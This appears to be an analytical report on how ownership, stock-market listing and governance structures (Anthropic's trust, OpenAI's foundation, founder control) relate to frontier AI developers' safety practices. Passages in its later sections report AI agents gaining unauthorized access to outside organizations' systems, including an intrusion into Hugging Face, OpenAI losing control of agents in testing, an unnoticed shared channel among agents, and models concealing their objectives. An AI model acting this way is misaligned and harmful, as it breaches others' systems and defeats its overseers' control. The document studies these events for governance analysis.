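A company can keep its promise to publish a safety framework by publishing a vague one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates the contents of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The study, done for SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management, adapted these criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies risks, sets limits on them, reduces them and decides who is responsible. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider".

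All twelve frameworks scored low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A framework combining the best provisions from all twelve would have scored only 54%.

The five private companies average 20.4% and the six listed ones 17.2%. As in the other ratings, the private group is divided, with Anthropic and OpenAI at 34% and 33% and xAI, Magic and Cohere at 16%, 11% and 8%. The listed firms all scored between 10% and 21%. G42, which is in neither group, received 24%, but SaferAI helped write its framework.

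These averages leave out companies that never published a framework. Counting each of them as zero reverses the order, with listed firms at 12.9% and private firms at 10.2%. The vanished climate targets in Jiang and colleagues' study posed the same problem.

Founder control may affect one part of the ratings. Microsoft and Amazon scored 25% and 21% for the quality of their decision-making and oversight, while founder-controlled Meta and Google scored 15% and 12%. Founders who cannot be outvoted may see less need for internal checks on their decisions. But this comparison covers only four companies, and Meta and Google scored much higher than Microsoft and Amazon on identifying risks.

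A company may also fail to follow a strong framework. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that usually describes a model's test results, although xAI had committed in its framework to share such results. An earlier draft of the framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack abilities, and xAI left the limits out of the final version, published in August 2025.

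The ratings are also out of date. Anthropic's score applies to its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI has since updated its ratings.

### Openness about models

The fourth scorecard measures how much companies disclose in general, from the data they train on to the number of people who use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Only some of these concern safety, such as whether a company discloses its risk thresholds or its commitments to governments.

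IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Listed companies average about 46 and private ones about 37, but without IBM the listed average falls to about 34, below the private average. These averages are approximate because six companies' scores were calculated by combining their 2024 totals with the changes reported for 2025.

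The type of customer a company serves predicts its openness far better than the type of owner it has. IBM, Amazon, AI21 Labs and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, have an average score of about 68, compared with about 29 for the other nine companies.

| | Listed firms | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Sell mainly to businesses | 67 (Amazon, IBM) | 69 (AI21 Labs, Writer) |
| Sell to consumers or to both | 33 (Alibaba, Google, Meta) | 27 (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI) |

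This is surprising if pressure comes mainly from the public, since Baron and Diermeier's account of boycotts suggests that companies with well-known consumer brands should be the easiest to influence. Business customers may ask more detailed questions before they build a model into their products. But they do not always get answers. One company declined to take part, saying that this kind of transparency is not appropriate for firms that sell to businesses.

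Releasing model weights for anyone to download is a less reliable sign of openness, because a company can do it without explaining how it made the model. The five companies whose main model had open weights average 50, compared with about 35 for the rest. But among those five, IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30.

The Forum members' advantage disappears in this index. The five it covers average about 38, slightly below the average of 42 for the other eight companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, Forum members are more careful than other companies about safety practices that outsiders follow closely, but are not more open in general.

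Effort also affects the scores. The seven companies that prepared their own reports for the index average about 54, while the six whose reports were compiled by the researchers average 25. Companies could correct mistakes or disclose more after seeing their draft scores, and this raised the average by 9.7 points, about as much as the gap between listed and private firms.

Many companies also received no score. Wan and colleagues invited 23 companies. Four of the ten listed companies prepared a report, as did three of the twelve private companies the paper names. Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Microsoft and Nvidia declined, so the listed average excludes half of the listed companies invited. If these five declined because they had little to disclose, the listed average is too high.

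### What could hide or imitate an effect of ownership

Similar averages do not prove that ownership has no effect, because other differences between the groups could offset it. For example, listed developers tend to be larger and can afford more staff to write documents and answer surveys. If that raises their scores, a listed firm might score lower than a private one of the same size.

A company's overall size, however, is a poor predictor of its score. Apple and Nvidia, among the most valuable companies in the world, earned 13% and 50% on the White House indicators, while the much smaller Anthropic earned 80%. The scale of a company's work on advanced models probably matters more, but its effect is difficult to separate from that of Forum membership.

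Country could also hide a difference between private and listed companies. In the AI Safety Index, two of the four listed companies are Chinese, compared with one of the five private ones. American companies average 1.78 and Chinese companies 0.74, so the mix of countries lowers the listed average. Among American companies, private ones average 1.86 and listed ones 1.67. Among Chinese companies, the two listed ones average 0.88, higher than the 0.47 scored by DeepSeek, the only private one.

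A Chinese company's score may also depend more on its government than on its owners. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation to help them judge the companies in context. It then concluded that the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflect those regulations rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

All four scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. For example, the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. Yet listed firms did worst on hidden precautions in the studies of coal mines and factories. Listed developers could therefore match private ones on every published scorecard and still be less careful about precautions that outsiders can't see.

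The raters' own views also influence the scores. One of the institute's six domains is existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute says Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of such AI and sometimes dismiss them, so they would presumably reject being judged this way. But Mistral also received an F for current harms, partly for weak results on safety benchmarks, so its low rank does not depend on that disagreement alone.

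Raters who agree about the dangers of AI can still rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues rate Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments. They note that AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also counts evidence such as published safety research. Both companies are publicly traded and founder-controlled, so ownership doesn't explain the difference between the scorecards.

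A company's legal form may matter more than whether it is publicly traded. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places on three of the four scorecards, and both were private companies with a legal commitment to a public mission. But several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so shared beliefs could explain both companies' scores. Inflection was also a public benefit corporation, but it earned only 37% on the White House indicators.

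The scorecards also cover too few companies to detect anything but a very large effect. If the sixteen White House signatories were a random sample of many similar companies, the margin of error on the difference between listed and private firms would be about 22 percentage points either way, which is more than the gap between Amazon and Nvidia. For the AI Safety Index, the margin is about 1.4 grade points, roughly the difference between OpenAI and Z.ai. Combining the scorecards would not help much, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear on all four.

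## What a stock-market listing adds in law, and who holds the votes

A stock-market listing gives investors new ways to sue a developer over what it has told them, though it may not change the developer's safety scores. A safety framework matters mainly to officials, customers and staff before a listing, but afterward people may also buy shares because of it, and a false statement in it can become securities fraud. Shareholders can also vote on the company's conduct, although at several AI developers the founders can outvote everyone else.

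### From a promise to a lawsuit

A company that wants to list in the United States first files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors read. According to Jia's *The LLM Public Offering*, the filing must contain everything the official form requires, plus any other material information needed to keep its statements from misleading readers. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important when deciding whether to buy.

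If the prospectus falsely says that the developer tests every major model for dangerous abilities, buyers can sue the company under the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Once listed, the company must also file quarterly and annual reports. If a false statement appears in one of these, or in a speech or blog post, investors usually sue under a broader antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5. They must then show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood cost them money, normally by pointing to a fall in the share price when the truth came out.

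If a developer worth $100 billion skips its tests and its shares fall 2% when a newspaper reports it, shareholders lose $2 billion. If a quarter of the shares belong to people who bought them between the false statement and the exposure, those investors could claim up to $500 million. That equals the loss needed to make testing worthwhile in the earlier example, where outsiders had a one-in-ten chance of discovering the breach. Most such cases, though, settle for a small fraction of the estimated losses.

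Investors can recover nothing if the share price does not fall, however many people the untested model endangered. Armour and colleagues found that share prices did not fall when misconduct hurt third parties. Securities law may therefore add little protection against the dangers that safety frameworks mainly address.

Companies in other industries have paid large sums to settle claims over their safety statements. After a 2010 explosion killed 29 miners, investors accused the coal company Massey Energy of having misrepresented its safety record, and its new owner settled for $265 million. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle SEC charges over assurances it gave about the 737 MAX after fatal crashes. The Brazilian mining company Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle SEC claims that it had misled investors about its dams before one collapsed and killed 270 people. All three cases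 followed disasters, so they don't show that investors would sue over a skipped precaution that had not yet hurt anyone.

### Vague promises and printed warnings

A broken promise is fraudulent only if the company did not mean it when it made it. If a developer says "We will test every model before release" and changes its mind a year later, it has broken its promise, but investors will struggle to show that it lied. By contrast, "We test every model before release" describes current practice, so it becomes false as soon as the company skips a test.

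Courts also dismiss claims over puffery, meaning statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the health insurer Cigna over generic statements about its commitment to integrity and legal compliance. By the same reasoning, a developer takes almost no legal risk by saying it cares about safety, but takes a real risk by saying that outside experts tested a particular model. Stelling and colleagues gave developers lower scores for phrases such as "may consider", which are also the hardest to sue over.

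Warnings can also protect a company. A 1995 law shields listed companies' statements about the future if they come with meaningful warnings. The law does not cover initial public offerings, but judges apply a similar principle to them. The warnings in the risk-factors section of Anthropic's prospectus run to about 69,800 words, four and a half times the length of that section in Meta's listing documents, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

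These warnings cover some of the dangers that safety commitments are meant to control. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the prospectus describes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that have become better at concealing their objectives. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result". An investor who bought shares after this warning would struggle to claim that the company had promised reliable measurements. But the public also learns about dangers that a private company could have left undisclosed.

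A company cannot safely describe a danger as hypothetical once it has happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook, now Meta, for warning that outsiders could misuse users' data without disclosing that Cambridge Analytica already had. The Supreme Court left that decision in place in 2024. The ruling could matter for AI developers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents compromised parts of another company's systems in 2026, and that Anthropic found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Neither company could now safely describe such intrusions to investors as hypothetical.

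A lawyer for a newly listed developer would probably advise it to replace precise promises with vague ones and to publish more warnings. A listing could therefore make the developer's remaining promises more reliable while reducing how much it promises.

### Pending cases over AI

No court appears to have decided whether a developer defrauded investors by breaking a safety pledge. The pending investor suits mostly concern sales and schedules. In October 2026 a shareholder sued Google's parent, Alphabet, over its chief executive's statements that the Gemini 3.5 Pro model would arrive in June. The complaint alleges that the company hid disappointing training results that would delay the launch (Bot Mutiny, *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing*, 2026). A pension fund has sued Microsoft for allegedly concealing problems with its Copilot assistant and its cloud business (Levine,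 *Microsoft AI Class Action Lawsuit*, 2026).

Such cases could discourage caution. A developer might tell investors to expect a model in June, then quietly postpone it for extra safety tests. If its shares fell when the delay became known, investors could make much the same claim as in the Alphabet case. The developer could protect itself by announcing the delay promptly, but that might also lower its share price.

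One pending suit is closer to the conduct that safety pledges address. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. The suit alleges that Alphabet's directors ignored signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training models on creative works and people's voices. A derivative suit does not depend on a sudden fall in the share price, but this one concerns copyright and privacy law rather than a voluntary commitment.

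### What private developers already face

The antifraud rule also covers sales of shares in private companies. In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that human workers were handling. But investors in private companies find it harder to sue as a group, as the Theranos case showed, and they have no regular public filings to check.

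State law can apply to developers whether or not they are listed. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the intrusion described above, under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also cites OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations are unproven. Because the case does not depend on any loss to shareholders, it is better suited than securities law to addressing harm to the public.

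Private groups are using the same unfair-competition law against listed and unlisted developers together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private in October 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from them, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's governance.

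### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders of a listed American company can usually put a proposal to a vote if they have held $25,000 of its shares for a year or $2,000 for three years. Most proposals are only requests, so management can ignore them even if they pass. In 2023 and 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet to report on the risks of false information from generative AI. The AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Amazon to create a board committee on AI.

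The table gives approximate results for this early round of votes. The last column assumes that the founders voted against each proposal and that every share was voted.

| Company and meeting | Votes in favor | Founders' share of votes | Support among other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | 21% | No controlling founder | 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Meta, May 2024 | 17% | 61% | 43% |
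| Alphabet, June 2024 | 18% | 51% | 36% |

The proposal appears less popular at Meta than at Microsoft, but among shareholders other than the founders it was probably about twice as popular at Meta. Founder control can therefore hide outside shareholders' pressure as well as defeat it. But none of these proposals was a request that a company keep a promise about dangerous models, so they are weak evidence of whether shareholders would enforce one.

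Shareholders may also find it harder to get proposals onto the ballot. In November 2025 the SEC said its staff would stop reviewing most company requests to exclude proposals during the following proxy season, leaving companies freer to decide which proposals to exclude.

### Founders with most of the votes

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Both companies face the disclosure rules and investor lawsuits that come with a listing, but other shareholders cannot replace the directors against the founder's wishes. A safety promise at either company therefore depends heavily on its founder's views.

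Anthropic's co-founders hold 50.1% of the general votes through a single Class F share, which gives them no right to profits. The extra votes would help protect the founders from outside shareholder pressure, according to people familiar with the plan cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic describes itself in its prospectus as a "controlled company", a status that exempts a firm from some Nasdaq rules on independent directors.

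Lichtenberg reports a warning in the prospectus that holders of Class A shares, the class on sale, generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. Most of the shares Amazon and Google hold are in a class with no general votes. Public shareholders could have more influence if the founders disagreed, because when most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders lose their share of the vote if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days.

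The founders could keep control while owning very little of the company. They have about 240 million ordinary shares each, or roughly 10% of Anthropic together. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company and most of the general votes. They would then bear little of the cost of an expensive safeguard, but would also lose less if a disaster ruined the company.

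### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with five seats for trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The founders' votes decide the other three. Outside shareholders therefore cannot choose a director whom both the Trust and the founders oppose.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to give directors the accountability and incentives to balance profit with the public interest. Electing directors does not by itself let the trust decide whether to release a model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to leave that decision to the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.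 The trust's members include the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

A vacancy could also weaken the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in October 2026 and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. He would have had the deciding vote if the board had split three to three over a risky release. Those rules applied before the listing, and Anthropic may have changed them since.

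The trust's power is also not permanent. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not disclosed how large the majority must be, and the trust agreement is not public.

The prospectus suggests that insiders matter more than outside investors in a vote to overrule the trust. In June, before the listing, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) had presented such a vote as a way for investors to overrule it. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. If the founders' 50.1% counts in such a vote, outside investors can never form a large majority without them. The trust would then be fairly safe from impatient shareholders but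 would depend on the founders' continued support.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI is unlisted, but its safety arrangements are more explicit. According to Fried and Reiter, other investors can remove a director the OpenAI Foundation appointed only with two-thirds of the votes the foundation doesn't hold, and can remove no more than a third of the board in any year. The foundation can also veto changes to the company's stated public benefit.

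Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But chief executive Sam Altman or his designee normally decides whether a model is safe enough. To stop a release, the committee must therefore learn about a problem in time and be willing to overrule management.

Nine of the eleven foundation directors who supervise the company also sit on its board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who attends company board meetings without a vote. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, but that directors on both boards may find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

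Directors who sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards know more about the company's plans than outsiders would, and they can act on what they learn. But if they approve a risky release as company directors, they must later judge their own decision as foundation directors.

### What a public benefit corporation owes

OpenAI's commercial business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against the public's interests. According to Fried and Reiter, neither the law nor the courts have explained how to do this when the two conflict. A board could delay a profitable model to protect the public or release it to finance future safety research, and could defend either decision as a reasonable balance.

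OpenAI's charter is stricter. On safety and security issues, directors must consider only the company's mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The attorneys general of California and Delaware apparently required this rule when they approved the company's restructuring in 2025. Anthropic's charter had no comparable rule when Fried and Reiter examined it.

The public cannot enforce either company's duty to balance these interests. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Shareholders can sue if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of a private company's shares. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

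A listing therefore greatly increases the number of people who can sue. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, so shareholders needed a combined stake of $7.6 billion to sue. Each co-founder held slightly less than 2%, so none of them could have sued alone. Once the company is listed, a moderately wealthy investor or a small pension fund can. But judges generally accept a balancing decision if the directors were well informed, had no conflict of interest and acted within the bounds of sound judgment. Most investors also have more reason to complain about lost profits than about too little caution.

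State attorneys general may be more important than shareholders at OpenAI, because they can intervene if the foundation appoints or keeps company directors who act against the mission. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the staff, money or political support to do so effectively.

### Protection or false security

The case for these structures is strongest when a safety measure is expensive and investors want to abandon it. At an ordinary listed company, shareholders can replace the directors who insist on the measure. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's foundation can keep such directors in place, and OpenAI's charter requires its directors to ignore the lost profits. Founder control can offer similar protection if the founders care about safety, but it removes an important check if they do not.

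A common criticism is that these bodies will do too little. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a 2025 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted from its original commitments. It cites November 2023, when the nonprofit board dismissed Altman but could not withstand pressure from Microsoft and the staff. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and it could not run the company without them. Altman was back as chief executive within days.

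Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Reiter argue that such bodies can also do too much and defeat their own purpose. They compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave independent directors the power to protect the ice-cream maker's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they considered sales in Israel and the territories it controlled inconsistent with the company's values.

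The announcement led to lawsuits, counterboycotts and sales of Unilever securities by American states. Unilever then gave the licensee the right to sell the ice cream there permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Gioino estimates that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. The dispute probably does not explain the whole fall, since Unilever also made an unpopular bid for another company's consumer-health business during that period.

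Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. All but one of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats, and prominent researchers who were considered more cautious later left to start competing companies. But Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found the board acted because of a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. If so, the episode shows that directors struggle to remove a popular chief executive, but is weaker evidence about what happens when they try to stop a dangerous model.

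The comparison also relies on just three companies, and selling ice cream in a disputed territory has little in common with releasing an AI model. Fried discloses serving as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Even so, the argument identifies a practical limit on these bodies, since a board that loses the support of its staff, investors and business partners may be unable to enforce a decision it has the legal right to make.

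Anthropic's arrangement could avoid some of this danger because the trustees know that others can remove them. Fried told Gioino that the trustees will probably back down if investors strongly object. That makes a public conflict less likely but also makes the trust less useful when a safety promise is expensive to keep. If the founders now hold the deciding votes, the trustees will have more reason to worry about the founders' objections than about outside investors'.

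Nobody outside these companies can tell how the formal powers would work in a dispute over a dangerous model. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a system is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. They suggest that developers publish how many decisions changed after an objection, since a company may fix a problem before anyone has to halt a release.

A future listing could create pressure to change OpenAI's arrangement before any such test takes place. Fried told Gioino that if the foundation's control keeps investors from paying a reasonable price, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement.

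## What AI developers did before and after a change of ownership

Comparing one developer before and after a change of owner avoids most of the differences in country, size and beliefs that complicate comparisons between companies. Five developers changed their owner, legal form or listing status between October 2025 and November 2026: OpenAI, Z.ai, MiniMax, xAI and Anthropic.

A useful comparison covers changes to each developer's safety framework, what it published about its models, how much it let outsiders test them, how it treated staff who raised concerns, and whether it held models back from release.

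### OpenAI in the year after its restructuring

The October 2025 restructuring removed obstacles to a stock market listing, while the nonprofit foundation kept control of the board. The table's entries on the April 2025 clause and on Voice Engine are general background.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Added a clause in April 2025 allowing weaker safeguards if a rival released a risky model without them | Executives could override the internal safety advisory group |
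| Model documentation | Highest score on the White House indicators | Began disclosing further safety incidents in September 2026 |
| Outside testing | Full marks for red-teaming on the White House indicators | First place for risk assessment in the 2026 AI Safety Index |
| Safety staff | Dissolved the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024 | Dissolved the Mission Alignment and Preparedness teams |
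| Restraint on release | Kept Voice Engine, a voice-cloning tool, from general release in 2024 | Limited the Astra model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers |

*OpenAI Report Card* links the loss of the four safety teams to the restructuring. But OpenAI dissolved them over roughly two years, and two were gone by the end of 2024. Closing a team also doesn't prove that its work stopped, since its members may continue it elsewhere in the company. The timing of the last closure looks worse, because OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team shortly before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

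The intrusion exposed a failure of supervision that outside raters had missed. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had for months trained models with access to what was in effect a shared message board, and noticed this only after the intrusion. The Future of Life Institute had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI worked with a range of outside testers. So a developer can do well on the testing that outsiders see while failing to monitor its own systems.

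After the intrusion, OpenAI disclosed other incidents and asked California's governor for stronger rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. In September it appointed Paul Christiano to the foundation's board. Its agreement with California's attorney general required one more director who served only the foundation, and OpenAI met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline. Public alarm and the legal requirement explain these steps at least as well as the new ownership structure does.

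### xAI before and after it joined SpaceX

xAI had two changes of ownership within months, first when SpaceX bought it and then when SpaceX listed on June 12, 2026. The public record mostly covers the time before the listing.

| | Venture-backed, until early 2026 | Part of unlisted SpaceX, until June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Left specific limits on dangerous abilities out of the final version in August 2025 | No procedure linked a breached limit to a decision about release |
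| Model documentation | Released Grok 4 without a model card | Did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey |
| Outside testing | Not known | Was set to give the government early access to models |
| Safety staff | Dismissed the engineer Devin Kim in September 2025 | Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team |
| Restraint on release | Released Grok 4 although it exceeded the draft framework's limits on hacking abilities | Not known |

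Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and from a D to an F. The fall coincided with SpaceX's purchase of xAI, but the new owner may not have caused it. Reports about sexual images made with Grok contributed to the low grade, and they began around New Year, before the purchase. The institute stopped collecting evidence nine days before SpaceX listed, so the grade does not measure the effect of the listing.

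Kim's dismissal also happened while xAI was venture-backed, but he did not sue xAI and SpaceX until June 9, 2026, three days before the listing. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim joined in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. Kim alleges that the company fired him for warning that its neglect of safety would lead to unlawful acts, including discrimination and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and the allegations are unproven.

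According to Kim, Elon Musk expected xAI to test its models properly, but the co-founder Jimmy Ba ignored those instructions and fired Kim just before he was due to brief company leaders on AI safety. If this is true, even a controlling owner who wanted safety testing did not get it. Research on founder control usually assumes the firm does what the founder wants, but at xAI a manager may have had more influence than the founder. Kim has an interest in the dispute beyond damages, because he now leads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks he says xAI neglected.

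SpaceX had a disputed safety record before it bought xAI. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries among SpaceX workers, and some employees blamed a lax safety culture. The company has defended its record in court filings and elsewhere. SpaceX was private and founder-controlled at the time, so these injuries are not evidence that stock-market investors make companies less safe.

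*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in September, three months after the listing, Musk publicly supported a call to slow AI development, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. His support does not show how xAI now tests its models.

### Anthropic before and after its listing

Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft listing papers on June 1, 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. For the next five and a half months, it made every safety decision while planning to go public.

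| | Before November 19, 2026 | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Replaced its policy in February, weakening its promise to pause | Announced a 14-day wait before new frontier models work on capabilities research |
| Model documentation | Highest grade for information sharing in the 2026 AI Safety Index | Too early to compare |
| Outside testing | Promised in September to let evaluators work inside the company | Confirmed that evaluators had started |
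| Safety staff | Several safety researchers broke with the company | Began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work |
| Restraint on release | Restricted access to its Mythos model, then eased safeguards on later models in September | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

In September, Anthropic made a change that looks like relaxing safeguards to please customers before going public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that the company's updated models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer interventions over cybersecurity. Customers had complained that earlier versions refused too many legitimate requests.

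These figures don't show how much protection Anthropic gave up, if any, because they don't include how many dangerous questions now get through. If the old safeguards stopped 1,000 biology questions, 990 of them harmless, an 85% cut would leave 150 stops, which could include all ten dangerous questions or none of them.

OpenAI was also preparing to go public, but it became more cautious during that time. It announced that Astra had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. The prospect of going public evidently does not affect every developer in the same way.

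Criticism of Anthropic then grew as its own listing approached. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared days before the listing that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns.

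Eleven days later, on November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced the training delay. The company would use the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how well a model follows people's intentions and values. It could extend the delay if it was unsatisfied with its progress by January. Amodei attributed the decision to higher standards and denied that a particular incident had caused it, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The earlier criticism may still have played a part, since firms often publicize good works when campaigners target them.

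Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei explained that the company's filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had limited internal use of one model too, while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei gave no exact dates for these decisions, so some may predate the listing.

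The training delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, modeled the delay in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and estimated that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the large training run is on hold, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

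The 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to every new model that advances the frontier. During those two weeks, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly less capable. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of its research, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

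Critics consider this far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the only safe course is to stop. Anthropic has called the wait an experiment, so it could end it without breaking a permanent promise.

Neither measure is strong evidence that Anthropic keeps its promises as a listed company, because no earlier pledge seems to have required either one. The delay does count as restraint, because Anthropic slowed down alone in November. In June, it and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause only if competitors in several countries stopped too, as the Future of Life Institute describes. The delay could also hurt Anthropic's business more than it slows the development of dangerous capabilities, since a flagship model that arrives six weeks late could lose customers to a rival even if research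 has barely slowed.

Outside shareholders could not have stopped the delay, because the founders hold most of the votes. The decision shows what Anthropic's founders were willing to do soon after a listing, but not what a company would do if stock-market investors could replace its directors.

### Z.ai and MiniMax after listing in Hong Kong

Z.ai and MiniMax have been listed since January 2026, longer than the American developers, but there is less evidence about their conduct. Neither published its promised safety framework before going public, and Z.ai still lacked one five months later.

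The Future of Life Institute lowered Z.ai's overall grade from D to D− between the two editions of the index. Reviewers gave it an F for risk assessment, the domain that covers outside testing, and found no clear channel for staff to report problems. However, they considered Z.ai more open than other Chinese developers and credited it with some safety research built into its products and some capacity to respond to incidents.

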